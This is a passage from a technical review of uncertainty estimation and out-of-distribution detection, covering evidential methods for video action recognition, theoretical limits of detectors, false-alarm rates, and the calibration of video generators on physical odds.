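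DEAR also adds a calibration term to the loss, which penalizes predictions that are right but uncertain, or wrong but certain. A separate debiasing module addresses static bias, the tendency to judge an action from its scenery. During training, the module runs two extra branches designed to capture motion poorly. One receives the video's features in shuffled order, and the other processes them without combining information across time. Training pushes the main branch's features to be statistically independent of theirs, so that the main branch has to rely on the motion information they miss. Engineers remove the module after training.

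The researchers tested the module by training TSM on ten actions from Kinetics, a dataset of web videos, and then running it on Mimetics, where people perform the same actions out of context, such as surfing indoors. The module raised accuracy on Mimetics from 26.6% to 34.4% and left accuracy on Kinetics unchanged at 91.2%.

The debiasing module also seems to account for most of DEAR's advantage. With TPN and HMDB-51, the evidential loss alone scored 0.771, and adding the calibration term raised this to 0.775, still below softmax's 0.780. DEAR reached 0.792 only with the debiasing module. These results cover one network and one dataset, but they suggest that better features helped more than counting evidence did.

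The test also has three weaknesses. Bao and colleagues did not remove actions that appear in both UCF-101 and the "unknown" datasets, so a detector loses points for correctly recognizing one of them. The unknown clips come from different collections, which may differ in picture quality or editing, and a detector could gain points by responding to those differences. All four networks had already been trained on the 400 actions in Kinetics, so some of the unknown actions were new only in that UCF-101 has no label for them.

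### Several people in one clip: MULE

DEAR assumes one action per clip. The probabilities in a Dirichlet distribution add up to 1, so a woman who is walking and talking on the phone has to count as partly one and partly the other. *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced MULE, a method for scenes where people do several actions at once. It detects each person and combines their features with those of nearby objects and the surroundings. It then uses a separate Beta distribution (the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet) for each action to estimate the evidence that the person is doing it and the evidence that they are not.

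If E is a person's total positive evidence over all known actions, the main novelty score is

u = 2 / (1 + exp(E))

With no evidence for any known action, u is 1. With E = 3, it falls to 0.09.

The researchers divided the actions in two datasets into three groups. They trained on two groups, then tested on one of those and the group they had left out. On AVA, which has 15-minute videos with labels for each person, MULE's AUROC was 0.869, against 0.821 for a version of DEAR applied to a box around each person. On Charades, a set of home videos, DEAR scored 0.862 against 0.855 for MULE with a network of the same size, but a larger version of MULE reached 0.885.

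The AVA results need checking. Zhao and colleagues report that MULE has a false positive rate of only 4.98% when its true positive rate is 95%. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.90, so they cannot describe the same scores as the AUROC of 0.869. The test also left out people doing known and new actions at the same time, which is common. The paper counts someone as novel only if none of their actions is known, so a woman doing something the model has never seen while walking, a known action, would not count as novel.

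### Does the uncertainty track what a model hasn't learned?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more training data, as it did in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that evidential uncertainty does not shrink in this way, and two papers from 2024 developed the criticism.

Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of evidential classifier on growing amounts of data. Accuracy rose, but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They also proved why for a broad family of evidential losses. The best possible network under these losses outputs

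α_k = 1 + p(k|x) / λ

where p(k|x) is the true probability of label k, and λ is a setting that the engineer picks before training. The number of training examples does not appear. With three classes and λ = 0.1, S comes to 13 and u is 0.23. With λ = 0.01, S is 103 and u is 0.03. The engineer's choice of λ determines the uncertainty on familiar inputs, whether the network learned from a thousand clips or a million.

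DEAR uses a somewhat different loss. For a clip whose correct label is y, the main term is −log(α_y / S), which depends only on the predicted probability. Evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) gives the same loss, log 3, so this term doesn't favor either, although the method is meant to tell them apart. The calibration term does treat them differently, but it ties u to whether the answer is right, and both ambiguous and unfamiliar footage cause wrong answers. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that for losses of this type, different amounts of evidence produce the same prediction, so training doesn't settle on one amount.

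They also ran a simulation in which they drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference for the epistemic uncertainty that an evidential network should output. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from this reference, particularly where there had been no training data.

Yet evidential methods often do well at OOD detection. Jürgens and colleagues think this is because detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones, even if the scores aren't meaningful in themselves. Shen and colleagues show that the methods work much like the energy score, with S in the role of Σ exp(ℓ_i). Their remedy is to train several networks on different subsets of the data and then train one evidential network to imitate the group. The resulting network detected unfamiliar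 images better, especially on a dataset with 100 classes, but this approach brings back the extra computation of training an ensemble. None of these experiments used video.

*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) shows that an evidential network cannot learn from examples to which it assigns no evidence. The paper links this problem to lower accuracy on large, complex datasets and proposes an extra training term to fix it.

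*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, accepts that the theory doesn't guarantee correct uncertainty estimates. It cites defenders' reply that engineers should use the method as a heuristic, because it gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty with the help of early stopping and a training term that rewards spread-out predictions. That seems fair for ranking clips by unfamiliarity, but it removes the main reason for choosing u over a score that takes less computation, such as energy. A reading of u = 0.1 on the kitchen camera also means little until somebody has checked it against real footage.

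### Learning new actions from a few examples

*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) tests a harder version of the open-set problem. A model is given one or five example videos of each of five actions, then must classify a new clip as one of those actions or reject it as something else. The unknown clips came from the same dataset as the known ones, so the model could not use differences in source to tell them apart, as DEAR might have.

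They compared the maximum logit with a small additional network, the feature-residual discriminator. This network receives the difference between the new clip's features and those of the most similar known action, and learns to judge whether the two match. These are the results for SAFSAR, the stronger of their two models, with five examples per action:

| Dataset | Accuracy on known actions | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, discriminator |
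|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 74.1% | 0.715 | 0.766 |
| SSv2 | 74.1% | 0.771 | 0.816 |
| HMDB51 | 79.7% | 0.818 | 0.879 |
| NTURGBD | 91.6% | 0.914 | 0.943 |
| UCF101 | 98.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The accuracy column is for the model without the discriminator. The discriminator helped on every dataset, but results varied far more between datasets than between scores. On UCF101, where the scenery often reveals the action, even the simple score was nearly perfect. On Diving48, where every clip shows a dive and only the movements differ, neither score did well. A product that has to notice an unfamiliar movement in a familiar room faces a task closer to Diving48. Accuracy and rejection were strongly correlated, which fits the idea that both depend on features that separate the actions clearly, but five datasets are too few to say much about this.

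Berti and colleagues also compared the maximum logit with the maximum softmax probability for SAFSAR on SSv2, a dataset of hands interacting with objects. The maximum logit was consistently better, as the example with (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) suggests.

They also tried adding a "none of the above" class. With one example per action, it raised SAFSAR's AUROC slightly on Diving48, from 0.685 to 0.702, but cut it from 0.946 to 0.752 on UCF101, where accuracy on known actions also fell from 95% to 80%. The researchers suspect that, with the extra class, the model memorized the scenery in the unknown training clips instead of learning a general idea of an unknown action. The discriminator also trains on clips labelled as unknown, and the benchmark has no night or thermal footage, so the discriminator's success may not carry over to new conditions.

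### Robots that watch for unfamiliar scenes

Experiments with robots can test what happens after a detector flags unfamiliar input. Seligmann and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, two models that control robot arms from camera images and instructions. To avoid the problem of web-scale training sets, they measured distance from the demonstrations used in the final stage of training, which the engineers have.

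Each model predicts a sequence of upcoming movements, starting from random noise. The researchers fixed the noise so that only the robot's observations could change the features. They computed a separate mean and covariance for each position in the sequence and used the largest of the resulting distances as the score. Preparing these statistics took about an hour for one task. A second detector checks whether the robot's latest plan agrees with the part of its previous plan that it has not yet carried out. The full system warns if either score passes its threshold, and it slowed the robot's computations by only 1% to 2%.

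Each model made roughly 80 attempts at each of six real tasks. The tests measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of failed attempts for one that guesses. For the distance score, the area ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 with X-VLA and from 0.58 to 0.95 with π0.5. The consistency check did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, the distance score did better in three, and two were ties. So unfamiliarity was often not the best predictor of failure, although the distance score tended to warn earlier. The distance score was better at catching robots that kept repeating a movement, while the consistency check was better at catching robots that moved erratically and jerkily.

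Both can miss a robot that stops smoothly partway through a task or doesn't follow its instructions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds a vision-language model for these cases, which answers questions about a video of the robot's progress. The footage may be unfamiliar to that model too. Failure detectors such as *SAFE* generally get their thresholds from familiar conditions, according to *SAFECAST* (2026). That paper investigates whether training a detector on deliberately altered examples makes it more reliable when conditions change.

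## Why detectors miss unfamiliar footage

OOD detectors assume that footage unfamiliar to the model will produce an unusual number, such as a low probability or a large distance. Theory and experiments give several reasons why that number can look normal instead. Most experiments used still images, but the mathematics also applies to video frames.

### Confidence that grows away from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of classifier can become more confident as its input gets less like its training data. The classifier is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region,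 every output score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Suppose somebody multiplies an input x by a growing number α. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the score for label k is

ℓ_k(αx) = α v_k + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The gaps between scores grow with α. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the probability of the label with the largest v_k approaches 1. If "phone" leads "wallet" by 0.2α and there are no other labels, its probability is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

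The proof requires that no two labels have identical slopes in that region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant only delays the effect, and a confidence threshold lets these inputs through. If the top score itself keeps rising, the energy score will also indicate that the input is increasingly familiar.

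In video, α cannot grow without limit, because pixel values have a fixed range and brightening a kitchen frame soon turns it white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, though the same technique can produce images that a network labels with high confidence. The proof also doesn't cover vision transformers like the one in Molmo2, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Distance-based scores may escape the problem, since a network's internal features normally move away from the training features as the input grows. So the theorem shows that confidence need not fall on strange inputs, but it doesn't predict what a classifier will do with thermal footage.

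Using a radial basis function network prevents the effect. In this kind of network, each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks with its distance d from the input, as exp(−γd²). When the input is far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each label about the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved how far away an input must be for this to happen, but left finding a class of ordinary neural networks with the same guarantee as an open problem.

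Changing the training can also reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar images. In one experiment, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, made from random or scrambled pixels and then blurred, and the loss penalized confidence on them. Networks trained this way were still confident about images close to the noise, so a second version searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalized that. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. However, it doesn't guarantee low confidence on all unfamiliar input, and some of that input, such as thermal footage of a kitchen, looks nothing like the noise used in training.

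### Footage that is too probable

A detector can ignore labels and estimate how probable the footage is. Engineers train a generative model on ordinary footage, and the model assigns each new input a probability density p(x). If unfamiliar footage has a low density, a threshold on p(x) will catch it.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a model that computes densities exactly. The paper measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

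| Training images | Score on training images | Score on new images of the same kind | Score on images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher density than their own training images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about one bit per number means a typical house-number image had roughly 2^3,000 times the density of a typical training image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than its own training images.

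Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap, in a simplified version of Glow, to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density. In a bell-shaped distribution, for example, density is highest at the centre, so images that cluster there score higher than training images spread widely around it. Yet in 3,072 dimensions, almost every sample from a standard bell curve lies about 55 units from the centre. This suggests using a typicality test, which would suit the house numbers because it flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low.

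Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a problem that the repair doesn't solve, which is that density depends on how somebody chooses to describe the data. Suppose the average brightness x of a camera's clips runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so bright clips are common. The cumulative probability F(x), the share of clips no brighter than x, is x². If engineers replace each brightness by its cumulative probability, then for any u between 0 and 1

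P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

The share of new values up to u is u, so the new values are uniform. Every clip now has a density of 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any clip. The conversion can be reversed, so it loses no information. The same steps work for any continuous density that is positive throughout its range.

In general, a new scale z = f(x) divides the density by the slope of f. Taking the fourth power of brightness even reverses the ranking:

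| Scale | Density of a dark clip (x = 0.1) | Density of a bright clip (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The share of clips darker than 0.1 is 1% on all three scales. Le Lan and Dinh extend the argument to images and prove that a suitable change in how the data are described can give the points almost any densities. They concede that engineers rarely choose a description to defeat a detector. However, cameras also transform brightness and colour in ways that nobody designed for detection.

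Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the failures come from poor density estimates instead. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, so a perfect model would give unfamiliar images a density of zero on any scale. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption because even slight pixel noise makes the two kinds of image overlap. Estimation errors probably explain part of the Glow result, but we could not determine the right scale just by building a better model.

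A more useful measure is p(x) divided by the density q(x) of some background collection of footage. A change of scale divides both densities by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. If q is uniform over brightness, the dark clip has a ratio of 0.2 on all three scales. But someone has to choose q, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar footage will look like.

### No detector for every novelty

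*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a better algorithm could do without that guess. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest error possible for its class of models as the training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection, whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar.

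If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any class of models that can both accept and reject inputs. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar footage can overlap. Suppose blurred clips make up 10% of familiar footage and 50% of unfamiliar footage. Accepting blurred clips causes fewer errors than rejecting them if less than a sixth of all clips are unfamiliar, and more errors if the share is higher. Familiar training clips contain no information about which case applies.

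Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is unlearnable under three conditions:

- The class of models has limited flexibility in a technical sense (a finite VC dimension), as neural networks of a fixed size generally do.
- For every input, at least one model in the class would reject it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a model in the class can accept.

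Roughly, a finite training set leaves gaps, and footage that falls in them could be either familiar or unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a metric that doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs.

Detection becomes learnable when the possibilities are narrower. If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn to separate them. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but a 32-by-32 colour image has 256^3,072 possible versions, far too many for a training set to cover. Detection is also learnable with a finite number of possible familiar distributions if, for each one, a single model can be nearly optimal both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind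 of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Another result assumes that the class of models contains a perfect detector and that the combined data is neither too crowded nor too sparse anywhere.

The easiest restriction to picture is a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that if engineers know the gap is larger than τ, they can accept a new clip as familiar whenever it lies within τ of some training clip. No unfamiliar clip can be that close, and the accepted area grows to cover the familiar footage as training clips accumulate. The number of clips needed may depend on the footage, and no single number is always enough unless the familiar footage also has a limited spread. Known limits on how abruptly the density of either kind of footage changes can replace the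 gap.

Separation without a minimum gap is not enough, even under this more lenient standard. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and ordinary classification with the same models is learnable. Their counterexample uses models that each reject one number between 0 and 1. Ordinary classification with such simple models is easy, but no finite sample of familiar numbers shows which number to reject.

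These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector could still work well in one kitchen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. This explanation is plausible for thermal footage, which differs from colour footage in almost every pixel. It is less plausible for footage of somebody descaling a kettle when the training clips show people filling one in the same kitchen. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of such close cases as an open question.

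### Unsure of the label or new to the model

A difference that is obvious to a person may also be missing from the model's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Training had not rewarded the network for learning how dogs differ from cats, so the features of dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped. Likewise, a video classifier that tells "washing dishes" from "chopping vegetables" by the running water might confidently label a clip of somebody filling a vase "washing dishes".

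Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known label applies from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the familiar distribution. Scores based on a model's output measure the first, but people use them to detect the second. This can make familiar images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar images look familiar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects and fit more than one label, so models give uncertain predictions for them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores also missed many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

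Distance scores are also limited because only some features help detect any particular novelty. Keeping just the most useful features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection on others.

Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

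- **Ensembles and similar methods.** With unlimited training data, the uncertainty about the model's parameters vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images helped it detect most new categories. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in changed conditions, so a classifier might no longer recognize dishwashing at night.
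- **An extra "anything else" class.** A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Larger models.** Scale helped slowly. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet data, a simple classifier that had seen both kinds of image in training still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test.

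Li and colleagues call that last shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the model's features. That claim is too strong, because the classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better. The objection to ensembles also depends on a limit that real training sets may not reach. Kendall and Gal's depth model, for example, had higher epistemic variance on unfamiliar photographs, though it had trained on only 400 images.

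A score doesn't have to measure unfamiliarity to be useful. The common scores can help someone who would rather withhold an answer about a blurred clip, even a familiar one, than get it wrong. But an engineer can't rely on them to detect when a camera has started sending a new kind of footage, because the model may be confident about that footage too.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio of the input's density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones. That ratio is the inverse of p(x)/q(x), so estimating it requires the same guess about what unfamiliar footage looks like.

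### Five hundred alarms a day

Even a detector that works well can be impractical when unfamiliar footage is rare. Suppose a set of cameras produces 10,000 clips a day, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar clips but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 unfamiliar clips and raises 499.5 false alarms on the other 9,990. Only about 1.9% of its 509 daily alarms are real.

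This example assumes a generous detection rate. If a threshold with the same false-alarm rate misses 60% of unfamiliar clips, as the output-based scores did on images, the detector catches only four and fewer than 1% of alarms are real. AUROC does not show how few alarms are real because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar clips are. A conformal cut-off can hold the false-alarm rate near 5%, but that still produces hundreds of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one familiar clip in 1,050.

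Checking the day's 509 alarms is worthwhile only if catching an unfamiliar clip saves more than about 54 times the cost of a check. That could be true for a camera that guides a robot arm, but it is unlikely for a home video archive. At a minute each, the checks would also take a person about eight and a half hours a day. The calculation assumes that somebody can estimate the cost of a miss and the share of unfamiliar clips, and that neither changes much.

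Pooling clips over time can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose software divides the day's clips into 2,000 groups of five consecutive clips and raises an alarm only if the detector flags at least three clips in a group. If errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per group falls to 0.12%. If the 10 unfamiliar clips also fill exactly two groups, the system catches both groups almost every time and raises about 2.3 false alarms a day, so nearly half of its alarms are real.

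Both assumptions are hard to meet. A camera that switches to thermal imaging produces a long run of unfamiliar clips, but a single strange event does not, and this rule would catch a lone unfamiliar clip only about 1% of the time. Consecutive clips from one kitchen also look alike, so an odd shadow may trigger the detector on all five. If errors within each group always occurred together, pooling would still cut alarms to about 102 a day, but only 1.9% of them would be real, as before.

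Engineers can also list the changes they expect, such as night, fog and thermal video, collect examples of each, and train a detector for those changes alone. The examples supply the information that Li and colleagues found missing when they tried to pick out the most useful features. If such a detector kept the 95% detection rate and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 20 alarms a day, and roughly half would be real. But each additional detector adds its own false alarms. The approach also assumes that new footage resembles the examples, so a detector trained on fog may miss smoke.

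## Uncertainty in models that generate video

A video generator's confidence is hard to check because a request has no single right answer. The probability of a particular video is a weak indicator of its quality. Generators also render their mistakes as sharply as everything else, so their uncertainty isn't visible in the video.

A video generator may produce very different videos from the same request for three reasons. The request may be vague, such as "a woman picks something up". The event may have several possible outcomes, such as a coin toss. Or the model may never have learned the subject, so its output is a guess. The remedy for a vague request is a clarifying question, and the remedy for an unfamiliar subject is more training. Variation in the coin toss needs no remedy, because a good generator should show heads about half the time.

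### A hundred videos for one request

*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) presents S-QUBED as the first method for measuring the uncertainty of video models. The method is meant to separate uncertainty caused by a vague prompt from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. It needs only a generator's output, so in principle it also works on closed commercial models. Many video products use a language model to expand the user's short request into a detailed prompt before generating the video, and S-QUBED builds on this step.

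1. A language model writes 10 detailed prompts that fit the request. For "a cat doing something", one might describe a cat licking its paws.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector. Software reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and fits a distribution to their directions.
3. The entropy of that distribution is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from the vague request.
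4. The generator makes 10 videos for each detailed prompt, 100 in all. A second embedding model turns the videos into vectors, and software fits a distribution to each group of 10.
5. The average entropy of those 10 distributions is the epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from what the generator hasn't learned. Adding the two entropies gives the total.

The fitted distribution is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

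f(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀx)

Here μ is the average direction, κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The entropy is

h = −log C(κ) − κ A(κ)

where A(κ) is the length of the average vector. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, with natural logarithms, h is 2.53 for evenly spread directions, 0.54 for κ = 10 and −1.77 for κ = 100. It can be negative because it describes a continuous density, so a single value means little and only comparisons between requests are informative. The balance between the two parts of the total also depends on the embeddings and the number of dimensions that the engineers choose.

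Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on one generator, Cosmos-Predict2, with captions from two collections of real videos, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They measured accuracy by how closely the generated videos resembled the real video behind each caption. They used Kendall's rank correlation because expected calibration error needs answers that are either right or wrong. Kendall's correlation is the share of request pairs that the uncertainty and accuracy rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If uncertainty is informative, the correlation should be negative. This measures only how well uncertainty ranks requests by accuracy, though the paper calls it a test of calibration.

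All the correlations were negative. The table gives the confidence level at which each one differs from zero.

| Dataset | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda-70M | 99% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| VidGen-1M | 89.9% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

Only two of the six reach the usual 95% level, both on Panda-70M. VidGen-1M's captions are all fairly detailed, so there was less vagueness to detect, which may explain its weaker results.

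A significance level also doesn't show how strong a relationship is. The project produced about 40,000 videos, 100 for each of about 400 requests. If each of the two datasets had 200 requests, a correlation of about −0.08 would reach the 89.9% level and one of about −0.12 would reach 99%. At −0.12, the request with higher uncertainty would have lower accuracy in 56% of pairs of requests, compared with 50% by chance.

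The accuracy measure also favors the method. The researchers tested four measures on 10 requests that people had ranked by vagueness, and kept the only one that correlated significantly with the ranking. That measure, the similarity between videos according to CLIP, captures content better than pixel-based measures do. But a vague request leads to videos unlike the single reference video even when the generator knows the subject. For example, a perfect video of a sleeping black cat scores lower if the reference shows a ginger cat eating. Part of the correlation would therefore appear even with a flawless generator.

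The test of the two parts has a similar problem. The researchers tested the aleatoric part on requests for which S-QUBED itself gave a low epistemic estimate, and the epistemic part on requests for which it gave a low aleatoric estimate. They then compared both parts with the same accuracy score. This shows that each part has some relation to accuracy, but not that the aleatoric part measures vagueness and the epistemic part measures ignorance. Training the generator on more videos of an unfamiliar subject would be a better test, since only the epistemic part should then fall, as it did in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment.

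### Does the sum add up?

Write ℓ for the request, Z for the detailed prompt and V for the video. Mei and colleagues state that

h(V|ℓ) = h(V|Z) + h(Z|ℓ)

The right-hand side is the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt. The entropy of the video alone, which the paper defines as the total uncertainty, is

h(V|ℓ) = h(V|Z) + h(Z|ℓ) − h(Z|V, ℓ)

The extra term is the uncertainty about the detailed prompt that remains after seeing the video. The paper's proof omits this term by mistakenly using the joint density of video and prompt inside the logarithm instead of the density of the video alone.

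A small example with a finite list of prompts shows the effect. Suppose the language model expands a request into either "a woman lifts a phone off the counter" or "a woman takes a phone from the worktop", with equal probability, and the generator makes the same video for both. The prompt has an entropy of 1 bit and the video has none once the prompt is fixed, so the formula gives a total of 1 bit. But the user gets the same video every time, and its true entropy is 0. The formula would be right only if the video revealed which prompt produced it. (With the continuous entropies that S-QUBED uses, the extra term must also be zero, but a value of zero no longer has such a simple meaning.)

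The entropy of the video splits exactly into h(V|Z) and the mutual information between video and prompt, which measures how much the choice of detailed prompt changes the video. Both terms are 0 in the phone example. The error therefore affects the total and the claim that the decomposition is rigorous, but the two parts can still serve as separate scores.

The name "epistemic" is harder to defend, because this part measures how much the videos vary once the prompt is fixed, and that variation can have causes other than gaps in what the model has learned. If the detailed prompt says that a woman tosses a coin onto the counter, a good generator's videos should differ in how the coin lands. A generator that always shows heads gets a lower epistemic score, even though it represents coin tosses less accurately.

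It is just as easy to mistake a low epistemic score for a sign that the video is right. In the paper's opening example, a generator was asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" on a beach and produced one of Albert Einstein. If it does so every time, the videos will look alike and the epistemic score will be low. Semantic entropy misses repeated wrong answers for the same reason.

### Getting the odds right

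Coins and dice have known odds, so researchers can use them to test whether a video generator produces different outcomes at the right frequencies. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on 50 scenarios, each with a fixed starting image and action, and had them produce 50 videos per scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled how each video ended. The correct probabilities follow from symmetry or simple calculation in half of the scenarios, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, while only the possible outcomes are known in the rest, such as rolling a bowling ball.

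Where the odds are known, the score is the total variation distance

½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

where p(y) is the share of the generator's videos that end in outcome y, and q(y) is the correct probability. A generator that shows 70% heads has a distance of 0.20, or 20 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. The 11 generators averaged 31.2. Even perfect generators would average about 8.3, because 50 videos never match the odds exactly, but chance would almost never take the average above 9.2.

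Cosmos 3 Super came closest to the correct odds at 20.5, and HappyHorse was furthest away at 43.1. In the scenarios without known odds, the generators showed between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes on average. These averages leave out scenarios in which fewer than 20 of the 50 videos had a readable, valid ending. LTX-2.3, for example, had the highest coverage of possible outcomes, but only 24% of its scenarios with known odds were included. The automatic labels matched the majority of human judges in 81% of the 888 videos where both gave a clear answer.

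*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using fewer scenes and formal significance tests. It tested six generators on nine scenes, with 32 videos for each combination. Of the 44 combinations with enough readable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the correct odds. With 32 videos, the test detects only large errors, so the other 16 may also be wrong.

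The most common failure was too little variety. Veo 3.1's die landed on the same number in all 32 videos. A method that treats variety as a sign of ignorance would count those identical rolls as evidence of knowledge. Sadeghi and colleagues note that S-QUBED does not check a generator's calibration against known physical odds.

Part of this concentration comes from a setting called classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the generator. On the one model that let users change it, weaker guidance made the outcomes more varied but left fewer videos with a readable ending. How much a generator's videos vary therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to what the model has learned.

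An experiment by Pu and colleagues shows where the odds come from. They fine-tuned Wan2.2 five times on videos of a falling pencil, changing only the share of videos in which it fell left. They asked each version for 50 videos of an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and 50 of a pencil already leaning left, which should always fall left. The table leaves out videos without a readable ending.

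| Left falls in training | Upright pencil: left / right | Left-leaning pencil: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 36 | 1 / 35 |
| 20% | 12 / 25 | 17 / 17 |
| 50% | 25 / 9 | 30 / 7 |
| 80% | 48 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
| 100% | 45 / 0 | 48 / 0 |

No version got both pencils right. The generators learned how often pencils fall left, but hardly used the tilt in the picture. The version that had seen only right falls almost always showed the left-leaning pencil falling right, which was wrong. The version trained on 20% left falls showed the same pencil falling left in half its videos. That variation is a sign of some uncertainty, but a user could not distinguish it from the proper uncertainty about how a coin will land.

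Language models do not supply the right odds either, which is a problem for S-QUBED's first step. When GPT-5.5 chose an outcome for each video and wrote a prompt for it, its choices were already at a distance of 44.3 from the correct odds before any video was generated. For all four generators tested, the resulting videos were further from the correct odds than videos made from the original prompt. S-QUBED treats the language model's 10 detailed prompts as a fair sample of what the request could mean, so a skewed sample would distort its estimate of vagueness.

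Writing the outcomes into the prompts in the correct proportions worked better. MiniMax H3's distance fell from 24.2 to 10.8, and the other three generators improved too. But across the four, only 38% to 58% of the videos showed the requested outcome. The method also requires knowing the odds in advance.

### A confidence for every part of the picture

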